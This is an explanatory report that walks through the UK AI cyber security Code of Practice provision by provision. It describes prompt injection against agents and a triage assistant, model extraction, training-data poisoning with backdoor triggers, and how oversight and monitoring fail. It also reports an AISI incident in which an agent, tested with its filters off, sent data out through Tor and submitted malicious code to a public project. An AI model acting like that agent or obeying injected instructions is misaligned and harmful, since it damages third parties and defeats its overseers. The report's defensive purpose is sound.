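David C recommends a stricter rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing information from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could not then open the clerk's files or send messages from the clerk's account. This would make the agent less useful, because it could not look up a supplier's payment and answer the supplier's question in one go. The risk assessment under provision 2.6 should reveal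 this conflict between security and usefulness, but the Code contains no guidance on resolving it.

DSIT wrote the Code before agents were widespread, and its provisions do not mention them. Sotiropoulos's guide does list "excessive agency", where an AI system can act beyond its intended scope, among its threats. The NCSC confirmed in a 2026 blog post, reprinted by New Business, that EN 304 223 applies to agents, but the NCSC's more detailed advice goes well beyond provision 2.6. The next table combines the six agencies' guidance with the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026, as reported in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

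| Subject | The Code | Official guidance on agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When to check access | No set time | At every request, with temporary credentials |
| Identity | No specific rule for agents | A separate identity for each agent |
| Delegation | No specific rule | Agents cannot change their own permissions, and any permission they pass on is approved or expires |
| Network access | Appropriate measures to secure the system | A sandbox (a closed-off environment), with connections blocked by default where possible |
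| Suitable tasks | The organisation decides | Only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| Stopping the system | An incident plan | The ability to halt an agent immediately |

The timing of checks matters because an agent's surroundings change. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker later compromises one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Provision 3.1.1 would partly help because it requires a new review of the risks when someone adds or changes a setting, but an attacker can compromise a tool without changing any setting.

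An incident in July 2026 at AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, exposed another gap. During a test of an agent with its usual protective filters switched off, security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff found that the agent had submitted a malicious code change to a real public software project. Provision 2.6 limits the permissions that organisations grant, but anyone can open an account on many public websites. An agent with unrestricted internet access could therefore do harm there without using any permission on the organisation's own systems, and only controlling its network connections would prevent this.

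Provision 2.6 is sound as a principle but too general to secure an agent by itself. An organisation could carry out one risk assessment at launch and reasonably claim to have met the provision. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace its interim advice. Until that guidance is published, a company that deploys agents should use the 2026 documents to supply the detail missing from the Code.

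### Functions that nobody needs

Provision 3.1.2 requires Developers to manage the risks of "superfluous functionalities", meaning unneeded functions that make a product easier to attack. DSIT's example is a product that uses only one kind of input but contains a multimodal model, which can handle several.

Suppose a company builds a text-only helpdesk on a model that also accepts images. It filters what customers type but forgets to disable image uploads. An attacker could send a picture of a written instruction, and the model might read and obey it because the filter checks only typed text. The company can prevent this by rejecting images before they reach the model. To show compliance, it could list the model's functions, mark which ones the product uses, and keep a test result showing that the system rejects an image.

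The same reasoning applies to tools, so a helpdesk agent that never needs to search the web or run code should not be able to. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a list of approved tools and versions, because every extra component gives attackers another way in.

The duty is to "manage" the risk, so a Developer may keep an unused function that has adequate protection. Often it has no choice, because a general-purpose model that answers helpdesk questions can also write poems and computer code, and the company cannot simply delete those abilities. It can only restrict the model's inputs, outputs and access to tools. The supplier of such a model cannot know which functions each customer will need, so the company building the product is better placed to turn off those it doesn't need.

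### A threat model for the triage assistant

Threat modelling means working out what an attacker might want, how they could get it and what would stop them. ETSI defines it as something done during design and development, but provision 3.1.1 extends it to changes at any stage, so a threat model would soon fail to meet the provision if nobody revisited it after launch.

For the hospital assistant that sorts patients by urgency, a short version might look like this.

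| Asset | Attacker | Route | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the queue | Someone who wants a patient seen sooner | Hidden instruction in a referral letter | Software removes invisible text, and a nurse checks the letter before confirming the ranking | A plausible instruction in visible text |
| Other patients' records | Sender of a letter | Hidden instruction to copy another patient's history into the summary | The assistant can open only the current patient's record | The current patient's details reach the wrong person |
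| Accuracy of the model | Someone who can alter the fine-tuning data | Poisoned examples that link a certain phrase to low urgency | The software firm checks its sources and tests the model on known cases | The tests never include the phrase |
| Privacy of patients in the fine-tuning data | Anyone who can query the assistant | Membership inference from confidence scores | The assistant shows no scores and limits queries | Patterns in the rankings still reveal something |
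| Availability | Someone who floods the online form | Thousands of long requests | Limits on each user, and manual sorting as a fallback | Delays at busy times |

The hospital has to do this work for its own circumstances because its need for image input depends on how the assistant is used. If patients only need to type, the hospital could safely block photographs in the online form. But some referral letters may arrive as scans, and the assistant would need image input if it has to read them. Removing invisible text from a PDF would not remove faint writing from a scanned page.

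The hospital can also watch for attacks in progress. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so failed requests to other systems can be an early warning. If the assistant repeatedly tried to open the records of patients it was not assessing, staff should check the letters it had just read.

Provision 3.1.3 lets the hospital consider cost. Having two nurses read every letter would reduce the first risk but might delay treatment for everyone. If the hospital decides to use only one nurse, it should record who accepted the remaining risk and why.

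### Human oversight

The hospital now relies on a nurse to notice when the triage assistant ranks patients badly. Principle 4 recommends that organisations build in the means for human oversight and make outputs easy for the people responsible to assess. It also recommends telling End-users about prohibited uses, so the hospital might tell nurses not to ask the assistant for drug doses.

The only requirement, provision 4.3, applies because the hospital relies on the nurse to control a risk. The hospital must "design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures" that make the oversight effective. The nurse's screen would need to give access to the original letter and let her change the ranking. A line in the staff handbook saying that nurses check the rankings would not be enough. Verifying the measures is the most demanding of these tasks. The hospital could do it by putting some deliberately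 wrong rankings into a training version of the system and counting how many the nurses correct.

The Code does not say how closely a person should supervise a system. According to Turner, the NCSC's interim advice distinguishes three arrangements: a person approves each action in advance, a person watches and can intervene, or the system runs without review. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, technical controls and named people responsible for the agent.

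Critics of human oversight object that people end up approving outputs they cannot check. One reason is that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners acknowledge, though they give no figures for how often reviewers miss errors. A nurse who has to confirm 200 rankings in a shift has little time for each, and if the first 150 look right, she may confirm the rest without opening the letters.

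Prompt injection makes the problem worse, because an attacker who controls the ranking may also control the explanation. A hidden instruction could make the assistant mark a case as urgent and invent chest pain in its summary, so the nurse would see a reason that matched the ranking. DSIT suggests explainable outputs to help people assess a system, but an explanation written by the same model is not independent evidence. She needs to see the letter itself, though even that might not reveal an instruction hidden in a scanned page.

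ICAEW reports the view that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers for more capable agents, whereas David C puts fixed technical limits first. The July incident supports David C on prevention. AISI staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and so were able to stop the tests, but the agent had already submitted the malicious code.

Human approval is more useful when organisations ask for it sparingly. The six agencies recommend it for actions that could have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, such as deleting important records, and want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions qualify. The hospital could let the assistant sort routine cases and require a nurse to read the letter whenever a ranking would move a patient ahead of others. If tests showed that nurses still missed most false rankings, the hospital could not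 honestly count their approval as a control under provision 4.3.

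## Principles 5 to 9: securing development

Principles 5 to 9 make up the Code's "secure development" phase, which begins once an organisation has decided to build or adapt an AI system. Twenty-two of their 31 provisions contain a "shall". As with the first four principles, the last column of the table lists evidence that the wording implies.

| Principle | Main requirements | Main recommendations | Evidence an organisation could show |
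|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Assets | Keep an inventory, track versions, plan for recovery from attacks on AI, check data and inputs, protect sensitive data and confidential weights | Be able to restore a known good state | The inventory, version histories, access logs, the result of a trial restoration |
| 6. Infrastructure | Review access controls, defend APIs, separate development from live systems, publish a disclosure policy, test an incident plan | Use cloud contracts that support compliance | API settings, a network diagram, the published policy, notes from an incident exercise |
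| 7. Supply chain | Follow secure supply chain processes, justify poorly documented models, re-run evaluations, tell users before updating a model | None that stands alone | A list of components, written justifications, evaluation results, copies of notices |
| 8. Documentation | Keep an audit trail of the design, release hashes, record where public training data came from | Record limitations and failure modes, the URL and date of each data source, and changes to prompts | Design records, published hashes, a searchable log of data sources |
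| 9. Testing | Test before release and again before deployment | Use independent testers, share findings, check what outputs reveal | A test plan based on the threat model, dated reports that name the version tested |

### An inventory of models, data and prompts

Provision 5.1 requires Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians to keep an inventory of their assets and the dependencies between them. DSIT does not define "assets". Sotiropoulos includes datasets, models, software, hardware and configurations, and for a chatbot he adds the components it uses to search for answers. Prompts also belong in the inventory, because changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, can alter a product as much as new code.

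For the hospital triage assistant, the software firm's inventory might list the laboratory's model and its version number, the fine-tuning data, the system prompt, the software libraries and the connection to each hospital's records. If the laboratory then announced a flaw in version 2 of its model, the firm could look up which products use that version and which hospitals run them. Without an inventory, the firm would have to ask its engineers what they remembered, and attackers who read the same announcement could exploit the flaw in the meantime.

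Provision 5.2 adds version control. The firm should keep matching versions of the model, data and prompt together, because an old model may behave differently with a new prompt. Sotiropoulos accepts that restoring a known good state is not always possible. If poisoned data entered the training set before the firm made its oldest backup, every backup contains it too, and the firm may have to train a new model.

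Provision 5.4.1 requires checks on data and inputs, but only as far as each organisation has access to them. The hospital can check referral letters but not the laboratory's training data. In this part of its standard, ETSI added two cross-references that both seem to be wrong and would make more sense if swapped. One points to the supply chain clause for details on securing data. The other points to the infrastructure clause for provisions on open source, which that clause does not mention.

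### How much protection do model weights need?

Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without the developer's filters, query limits or monitoring, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The copy can be small enough to fit on a memory stick. A model with 13 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 26 gigabytes.

Provision 5.4.2 is the only provision that mentions weights. Where training data or weights "could be confidential", Developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". A laboratory that publishes its weights does not need to keep them confidential, but it still has to stop people tampering with the original files.

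It is hard to decide what the protection should be proportionate to. A firm with a fraud detector can compare the cost of security with what it would lose if a competitor obtained the model. If a frontier laboratory's model were stolen, much of the harm could fall on other people, for example if criminals used it to break into companies. The Code does not cover attacks that people carry out using AI, so a laboratory could ignore that harm and still claim that its protection was proportionate.

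The provision also does not specify what kind of thief a laboratory should prepare for, though a foreign intelligence service is much harder to keep out than a curious employee. DSIT sets no limit on how many staff may access the weights or how much data may leave the network, and does not require checks by anyone outside the company.

Sotiropoulos adds little here. For provision 5.4.2, he refers readers back to his general measures for sensitive data, such as encryption, role-based access, and alerts for unusual file access. He gives a provider of a large language model almost the same list as a mid-sized company with a fraud detector. The main addition, under provision 5.2, is isolated storage for the weights, which he takes from guidance by the US agency CISA.

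DSIT could not easily have been more specific in a document that also applies to hobbyists, and detailed rules for a few laboratories would soon have gone out of date. But it could have required Developers to write down which attackers they expect to stop. A laboratory can still include this in the threat analysis that provision 3.1 requires, and a customer or regulator would learn more from such a list than from a statement that the laboratory's protection is proportionate. A separate ETSI specification covers the computing platforms that AI runs on.

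### Rate limits and model extraction

An application programming interface (API) lets other people's software send queries to a model and receive its answers. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries and trains a copy of the model on the answers. The attacker never sees the original weights, but the copy may be good enough to sell or to practise attacks on.

Provision 6.2 requires Developers who offer an API to outsiders to defend against attacks through it, for example by limiting the rate of access. Without a limit, an attacker who needs a million answers to copy the triage assistant, and can send 100 queries a second from each account, could collect them from one account in just under three hours.

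| Limit on each account | Time with one account | Time with 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 hours | Under 2 minutes |
| 60 queries a minute | 11.6 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10 queries a minute | 69 days | 16.7 hours |

A limit of 60 queries a minute stretches the attack from an afternoon to nearly two weeks, which gives the company time to notice. An attacker who can open 100 accounts could still finish in an afternoon, so the company also has to check who is opening accounts and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. A stricter limit, such as ten queries a minute, would slow the attacker further, but a busy hospital may need more than that. Sotiropoulos leaves the figure as "X requests per minute" and recommends monitoring for sudden bursts of repetitive queries.

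Rate limits give almost no protection to very simple models. Suppose a credit-scoring model multiplies each of 20 facts about an applicant by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. If the API returns the exact probability, each answer gives the attacker one equation, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to work out all 20 weights and the constant. The better defence is to return less information. Sotiropoulos suggests that a fraud detector should report a risk category instead of an exact result. That measure comes under provision 9.4, which recommends, but does not require, checking whether outputs let people reverse engineer a model.

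DSIT also mentions attackers who use an API to poison a model rapidly. This attack works only if the model keeps updating its weights after release based on what users send it.

### Separate environments for training

Live systems receive traffic from outside, so attackers are more likely to break into them than into a closed development network. Under provision 6.3, Developers must create dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical barriers and minimal access rights. Non-public training data may be present only in those environments. An intruder who took over the triage assistant's web server would find the model but not the patient records used to fine-tune it.

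Sotiropoulos is stricter in places. He suggests that the fraud-detection company use anonymised or synthetic transactions even during development, and that it use an automated process to move approved models into live use so that staff do not copy files by hand.

Network separation cannot prevent a model from memorising parts of its training data and carrying them into the live system, where a user can sometimes extract them with the right question. Developers can test outputs for this, but provision 9.4 only recommends such testing.

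The wording of 6.3 also causes trouble for a hospital that retrains the assistant on its own patients' records. Doctors need those records every day, so the hospital has to keep them in its live systems. Read literally, the provision would forbid this once the hospital used the records for training. DSIT presumably meant it to apply only to the copy that an organisation prepares for training.

### Reporting a flaw in a model

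Provision 6.4 requires Developers and System Operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. In ordinary software, a researcher can often describe steps that trigger the flaw every time, but a model may obey a malicious prompt once in 20 attempts and stop doing so after an update. A company that wants useful reports should ask for the exact prompt, the model version, the settings, and how many attempts succeeded. It should also explain which problems it treats as security flaws, which would clearly include a prompt that reveals another customer's data but probably not one that only produces rude text.

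Provision 6.4 sets no deadlines. Sotiropoulos recommends that policies include times for acknowledging and resolving reports. In his example, a small open-access developer promises to respond within 48 hours. Fixing a flaw may take much longer if the developer has to retrain the model, but the developer can filter certain inputs or switch off a function in the meantime.

The UK government's *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation, which makes the capacity to fix flaws quickly more important. A published policy is enough to comply with 6.4, but a log of how quickly the company answered past reports would be better evidence that the policy works.

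Provision 6.5 requires organisations to have incident and recovery plans and to test them. An intrusion at Hugging Face, the model library, shows why testing matters. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, the company's security team tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the logs because they contained malicious commands, so the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. A test with realistic logs would have exposed the problem before a real attack.

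### Models and components from outside

Provision 7.1 requires secure software supply chain processes. The threat to ordinary components is large. ITPro's *The open source ecosystem is booming thanks to AI* reported that Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, identified 454,648 malicious packages in 2025. Companies also keep using components with known flaws. Software affected by Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in a widely used logging tool, was downloaded 42 million times that year, although fixed versions had existed for years.

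AI adds risks that the usual tools miss. Sotiropoulos points out that a software bill of materials covers libraries but not models or datasets, and the equivalent for machine learning is still developing. Some model files can also contain code that runs as soon as someone loads them, so he recommends scanning third-party models for such code before use.

Under provision 7.2, a System Operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must be able to justify its choice in writing. DSIT's example of a justification is that no other supplier existed. Sotiropoulos also allows a company to choose such a model because it performs better. In his example, a company finds a fraud-detection model on a public hub that raises fewer false alarms than any other but has no documentation, and its developer cannot supply more details. The company records the comparison and adopts the model, with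 extra monitoring and a gradual launch on low-risk cases.

The extra controls are sensible, but the security justification for them is weak. Someone who hides malicious behaviour in a model wants people to download it, so they have good reason to make it perform well on normal tasks. Good benchmark results explain why a company wants a model, but they are not evidence that it is safe to use.

If companies apply 7.2 strictly, they will have to write many such justifications. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (2024) found that, among usable models on Hugging Face, about 15.9% had documentation of the developer's evaluation and only 2.2% had documentation of risks, a category that includes bias and other limitations as well as security. In the published version of the study, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues also examined 789 models from the site's largest competitive leaderboard and found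 the high performers less accountable. These findings suggest that a buyer who chooses by ranking may get less information about what could go wrong.

Research offers such a buyer little help. Only 43 academic studies met the criteria of the University of Greenwich's review for DCMS, published in September 2026. The review also drew on 172 documents, such as guidance, from security agencies, standards bodies and open-source groups, and on an analysis of Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. The largest gaps concerned "upstream governance", meaning how producers of open-source AI control what goes into it before anyone else downloads it. The Code puts most of the work on the downstream company, which has to assess a model without good evidence about how its makers usually behave.

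Provision 7.3 requires Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. Re-running them could reveal that a model performs worse than its maker claimed or fails on the buyer's own cases. However, Sotiropoulos would let a company that builds a chatbot on another company's model consult the provider's evaluations instead of running its own. That does not fit the word "re-run", so it is safer to run at least a small set of tests and keep the results.

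Provision 7.4 also requires System Operators to tell End-users before updating a model, but it sets no minimum notice period. Sotiropoulos suggests a month, which suits a planned change but is too long to wait for an urgent security fix.

### What a matching hash proves

Provision 8.1.2 requires the laboratory to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components it makes available to others. The software firm calculates the hash of the file it has downloaded and compares it with the published one. If they match, the firm can be practically certain that it has the same file that the laboratory hashed.

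| What happened | Does the hash match? |
|---|---|
| The download damaged the file | No |
| An attacker replaced the file but could not change the published hash | No |
| An attacker replaced both the file and the hash | Yes |
| An attacker poisoned the training data before release | Yes |
| The software firm fine-tuned the model | No, and the firm has to publish a new hash |

An attacker who controls a download page can change both the file and the hash beside it. Sotiropoulos therefore recommends that open-access developers publish hashes on their own website and code repository as well as on the model hub. The attacker would then have to break into several places to change every copy of the hash. Model hubs are targets, as the intrusion at Hugging Face showed.

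Publishing a hash does not help if the model was already harmful when the laboratory calculated the hash, because the calculation works the same way on a poisoned model as on any other file. PoisonGPT, the altered model uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023, could have had an accurate published hash.

Hashes also don't help customers who use a model only through an API, because these customers never receive the file and depend on the provider to tell them when the model changes. Provision 8.3 recommends that Developers keep a log of changes to system prompts and other settings, and Sotiropoulos suggests recording the date, the person responsible and a description of each change. A provider could use such a log to check whether a sudden change in behaviour began with an edit to the prompt.

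### How few poisoned documents are enough?

Hashes cannot reveal poisoned training data. For data from public sources, provision 8.2 relies on record-keeping instead.

In October 2025, nine months after DSIT published the Code, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reported that an attacker needs only a small number of documents to poison a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, three for each of 24 combinations of training settings, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data.

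The poison was meant to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when someone uses a trigger. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on models of every size.

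| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share of the data in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 as noticeable damage, and the trigger raised it by more than 200 in the successful attacks. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model here, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. A person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or generate them in minutes.

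Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

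The figure of 250 may not hold for commercial models, which can be much larger than 13 billion parameters. A filter can easily spot random gibberish, and the experiment began with the poison already in the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get it there. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The attack is still plausible, because public web pages are easy to edit and an attacker can disguise harmful training text as ordinary prose.

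Manual checks would almost certainly miss the poisoned data. Suppose the 260 billion tokens come from 260 million web pages, of which 250 are poisoned. A team that read 10,000 random pages would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

### What would recording a URL and date achieve?

Provision 8.2.1 recommends that the record include at least the source of the data, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. Suppose a medical forum discovers that someone planted false posts between 3 and 9 March. A laboratory that recorded copying the forum on 5 March can find the pages and investigate. If its records show only a copy from January, it can rule out the attack and tell its customers.

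A company that can pay to train the model can easily afford to keep such records. At 200 bytes per entry, a log of 260 million pages would take up 52 gigabytes.

However, the record is useless until somebody reports an attack, and an attacker who placed 250 documents on 250 unrelated sites might never be noticed. The web page may also have changed since the laboratory copied it, or the attacker may have shown the poisoned version only to automated collectors. The recorded address and date would then lead an investigator to a harmless page. A Developer can avoid this by keeping the collected text, or at least a hash to compare with any copy found later. DSIT's words "at a minimum" allow this, but DSIT does not suggest it there.

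Many Developers download collections that others have gathered from the web. The collection's address and download date would tell a Developer almost nothing about a particular forum. The Developer needs the original address and date of each page, if whoever made the collection kept them.

Deleting 250 poisoned documents from the training data does not change a model already trained on them. The Developer may have to return to a version saved before those documents were used, if it has one, or train again from the beginning. More training on clean data might weaken the backdoor, but Souly and colleagues found that how quickly it weakened varied with how the poison had been mixed into the data, so a Developer could not assume that the backdoor had gone. A record of when each batch of data entered training would help to identify the last clean version. DSIT does not mention such a record, but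 it would fit the requirement to document how the model uses the data.

Recording a URL and timestamp for training data is also only a recommendation. A Developer could arguably satisfy the requirement in 8.2 by stating that it collected text from the public web in 2025 and used it for initial training, but that statement would not help anyone trace an attack. A buyer who cares about poisoning should ask whether the Developer can search its training data by URL and date, and could test the answer by naming a website and asking when the Developer last copied it.

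### Security testing

Principle 9 requires Developers to test, as part of a security assessment, every model, application and system they release. System Operators must also test a system before deploying it, with the Developer's support. The two tests reveal different problems. For example, a Developer can measure how often its model obeys hidden instructions, but only a hospital that uses the model to prioritise referrals can find out whether an instruction hidden in a referral letter changes a patient's place in the queue.

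DSIT does not list the attacks testers should try. Sotiropoulos recommends taking them from the threat model. He suggests testing a chatbot that accepts PDFs with instructions hidden in uploaded files, and a fraud detector with fraudulent transactions designed to look legitimate. His guide also includes red teaming, which DSIT had removed from the draft Code.

Under provision 9.3, Developers should share their findings with System Operators. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, tests show that a fraud detector misses more disguised attacks when the customer has bought from the same vendor before. A bank that knew this could add a separate check on unusually large payments to familiar vendors. Sharing is only a recommendation, so a Developer could keep the result to itself unless the weakness counted as a threat it could not resolve. Provision 3.2 requires Developers to communicate such threats.

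Testing is poor at finding backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, so it can pass every standard evaluation. Testers also cannot try every possible trigger, since a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 quadrillion three-token sequences. The records of training data matter partly because a clean test result cannot rule out poisoning.

Provision 9.2.1 recommends independent testers with skills relevant to the system. Developers benefit from a clean result and may overlook weaknesses in their own assumptions, so there is a good case for making independent testing compulsory. DSIT probably didn't because the Code applies so broadly. A requirement would have obliged a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to hire outside testers, although DSIT could have limited it to systems that can do serious harm.

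Deciding who qualified would also have been hard. Sotiropoulos advises companies to hire accredited penetration testers and refers to CHECK, an NCSC scheme that predates today's language models. An accredited tester may be skilled at breaking into networks but have little experience of attacking a model. The supply of specialists was uncertain too. The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* did not start surveying providers until November 2025, ten months after the Code came out.

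DSIT does not define "independent". A separate team within the same company might qualify, although Sotiropoulos generally means outsiders. He suggests that small open-access developers who cannot afford professionals invite volunteers from the open-source community. A buyer who wants an external test can require one in the contract, and should check that the report identifies the exact version tested, because the result may not hold for the next version.

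## Principles 10 to 13: deployment, maintenance and end of life

The last four principles apply once a system is in use and when its owner retires it. Nine of their 15 provisions contain the word "shall".

| Principle | Main requirements | Main recommendations | Evidence an organisation could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10. Communication with users | Tell End-users how the system uses their data, explain its limits, announce security updates | Support End-users and Affected Entities during and after an incident | Privacy notices, user guides, dated announcements |
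| 11. Updates | Supply and deliver security updates where possible, plan for systems that cannot receive them | Retest after major updates, help System Operators assess changes | Update history, contingency plan, test results for each version |
| 12. Monitoring | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs, monitor performance and, where useful, internal states | Logs, alert settings, notes on what staff investigated |
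| 13. Disposal | Involve Data Custodians, securely dispose of or delete assets | None | Custodians' approvals, deletion records, a list of remaining copies |

### What users need to know

Provision 10.1 requires System Operators to tell End-users where and how the system will use, access and store their data. The hospital running the triage assistant may not know whether the software firm reads patients' messages or retrains the model on them, so an external Developer must give the System Operator that information.

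The hospital also has to explain the assistant's limitations and likely failures. Warning nurses that it often misreads faint scans would be much more useful than saying only that it can make mistakes. In an example from Sotiropoulos, the operator of a fraud detector warns users that predictions may be less accurate in unusual market conditions. He also takes "accessible" guidance to include formats that work for disabled people, such as text that a screen reader can read.

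Provision 10.2.2 requires System Operators to announce and explain security updates. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a hiring chatbot stops accepting Word documents after a security patch. Staff who don't know the reason might paste the text of a CV into the chat instead, along with any instruction hidden in it.

### Why patching a model is different

Many updates to an AI product are ordinary software patches. Sotiropoulos suggests patching the software packages around a chatbot weekly. A flaw in the model itself, such as the triage assistant following hidden instructions, is harder to fix because there is no single line of code to correct.

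Further training may reduce the problem, but it changes weights that also affect other behaviour. If the software firm trains the assistant to ignore instructions in referral letters, the new version might also ignore a doctor's genuine request to see a patient urgently. Developers cannot reliably predict such side effects or test for all of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* reported the NCSC's warning that a model may face billions of possible inputs.

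Provision 11.2 recommends that Developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. DSIT does not define "major". Sotiropoulos's examples include retraining on new datasets and moving a chatbot to a new major version of its underlying model. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it needs retesting, because a one-line edit to the system prompt can remove a safeguard. It would be safer to ask whether the change could affect any behaviour that the product's security depends on.

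Retesting may be less optional than it appears from provision 11.2. Provision 9.1 requires Developers to test all the models they release, and a retrained model has new weights, so it is arguably a new release. DSIT does not explain how the two provisions relate to each other.

Some models keep learning from their users and may change several times a day, too often for human testers to run a full round of attacks on each version. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* recommends automated checks that call in a person when a measurement moves too far from its earlier value. Developers can also run the old and new models in parallel, or try the new one on a small group of users first.

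Provision 11.1 requires security updates only "where possible", and 11.1.1 requires a contingency plan for systems that cannot receive them. Sotiropoulos gives four examples, all involving old software or outdated libraries. His remedies include isolating the system from the rest of the network, limiting queries and logging more. None of his examples involves a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, such as prompt injection. The hospital's plan for the assistant would need to cover both kinds of problem, perhaps by letting staff stop it from reading attachments and sort letters by hand.

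### Comparing versions before switching

Provision 11.3 recommends that Developers help System Operators evaluate changes, for example through preview access and versioned APIs. With a versioned API, the customer's software specifies which model version to use for each request, and the provider keeps the old version running for a time after releasing a new one. Without this, a provider could replace the model and the hospital might find out only when the rankings changed.

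Suppose the hospital has 500 test letters and sends them all to both versions.

| Result | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed a hidden instruction (50 letters) | 12 | 2 |
| Ranked an urgent case too low (100 letters) | 4 | 11 |
| Ranked a routine case too high (350 letters) | 21 | 20 |
| Total errors | 37 | 33 |

Version 4 is much harder to manipulate and makes fewer errors overall, but it misses seven more urgent patients than version 3. The hospital could send these results to the software firm and stay on version 3 with extra checks until the firm improves version 4. It could also run version 4 in the background on real letters, without showing nurses its rankings, and then introduce it in one clinic, switching back if something went wrong.

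Staying on an old version also means keeping its flaws, and providers eventually withdraw old versions. The Code sets no minimum time for keeping old versions available, so a System Operator that needs three months for testing should write that period into its contract. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a large provider that offers previews every quarter. For open-access models, he suggests giving selected customers early versions under confidentiality agreements, with instructions for hosting and evaluating them.

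### Logs that nobody has to read

Provision 12.1 requires System Operators to log system and user actions, but 12.2 only recommends analysing the logs. A hospital could therefore comply with 12.1 by storing logs that nobody opened until a patient complained. Those logs would still help investigators, but they would not shorten an attack under way.

Analysis can also reveal drift, where a model's results get worse because its input data has changed. In the triage assistant's logs, drift and attacks might look like this.

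| Pattern | Likely cause | What staff should check |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent rankings rise slowly at every clinic, and nurses confirm most of them | More patients are seriously ill, as in a flu season | Whether nurses are still reading the letters |
| Nurses raise more and more low rankings, mostly for one new illness | Drift, because the training data is older than the illness | Results on recent cases |
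| After an update, nurses raise nearly every ranking for letters containing a certain phrase | Poisoned fine-tuning data | The software firm's data records |
| Letters from one sender suddenly rank as urgent, and nurses lower them | Hidden instructions | The original files |

Most of these patterns depend on nurses correcting the assistant's mistakes. If nurses approved every ranking without reading the letter, the logs would show an assistant that was always right.

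A rare trigger is hard to find even when nurses are careful. If 10 of each month's 20,000 letters contained the phrase, the monthly averages would barely change. To find the trigger, staff would have to group the corrected cases and look for shared wording.

Provision 12.4 recommends monitoring performance over time. Sotiropoulos says that a chatbot needs no drift detection if its developer doesn't train the model on users' prompts, and ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats this. The advice is too narrow, because a model that never changes can still perform worse when the world changes, and the NCSC includes this in its account of drift. The hospital should monitor the assistant even if the software firm never retrains it.

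### Logging and privacy

Sotiropoulos advises chatbot operators to log details such as times and session numbers, but not full prompts and responses unless they anonymise them or explicitly need them for troubleshooting. By contrast, Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reported that the NCSC's later advice was to log plenty of data, up to the model's full input and output, as well as any use of tools or APIs.

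Each approach has a drawback for the hospital. A log of times and session numbers would record that a letter arrived at 10:14, but not the hidden instruction in it. A complete log would be a second copy of thousands of medical histories, which the hospital would have to protect and eventually delete. Troubleshooting is an awkward exception because nobody knows in advance which letter an investigator will need.

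The hospital can avoid some of this duplication because it already keeps referral letters in patients' records. Its log could hold the record number, a hash of the file, the model version, the ranking and any tools the assistant used. An authorised investigator could then open the original and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. This works only if the hospital stores the letter exactly as it arrived, because software that removed invisible text before filing the letter would also remove the evidence.

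The symptoms that patients type into the online form may not be recorded anywhere else, so the hospital would need to store that text in full, encrypt it and tightly restrict access to it. DSIT sets no retention period. Sotiropoulos suggests keeping the chatbot's basic log for a year and an open-access developer's records for six months, but someone may discover poisoning after those periods end.

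### Monitoring internal states

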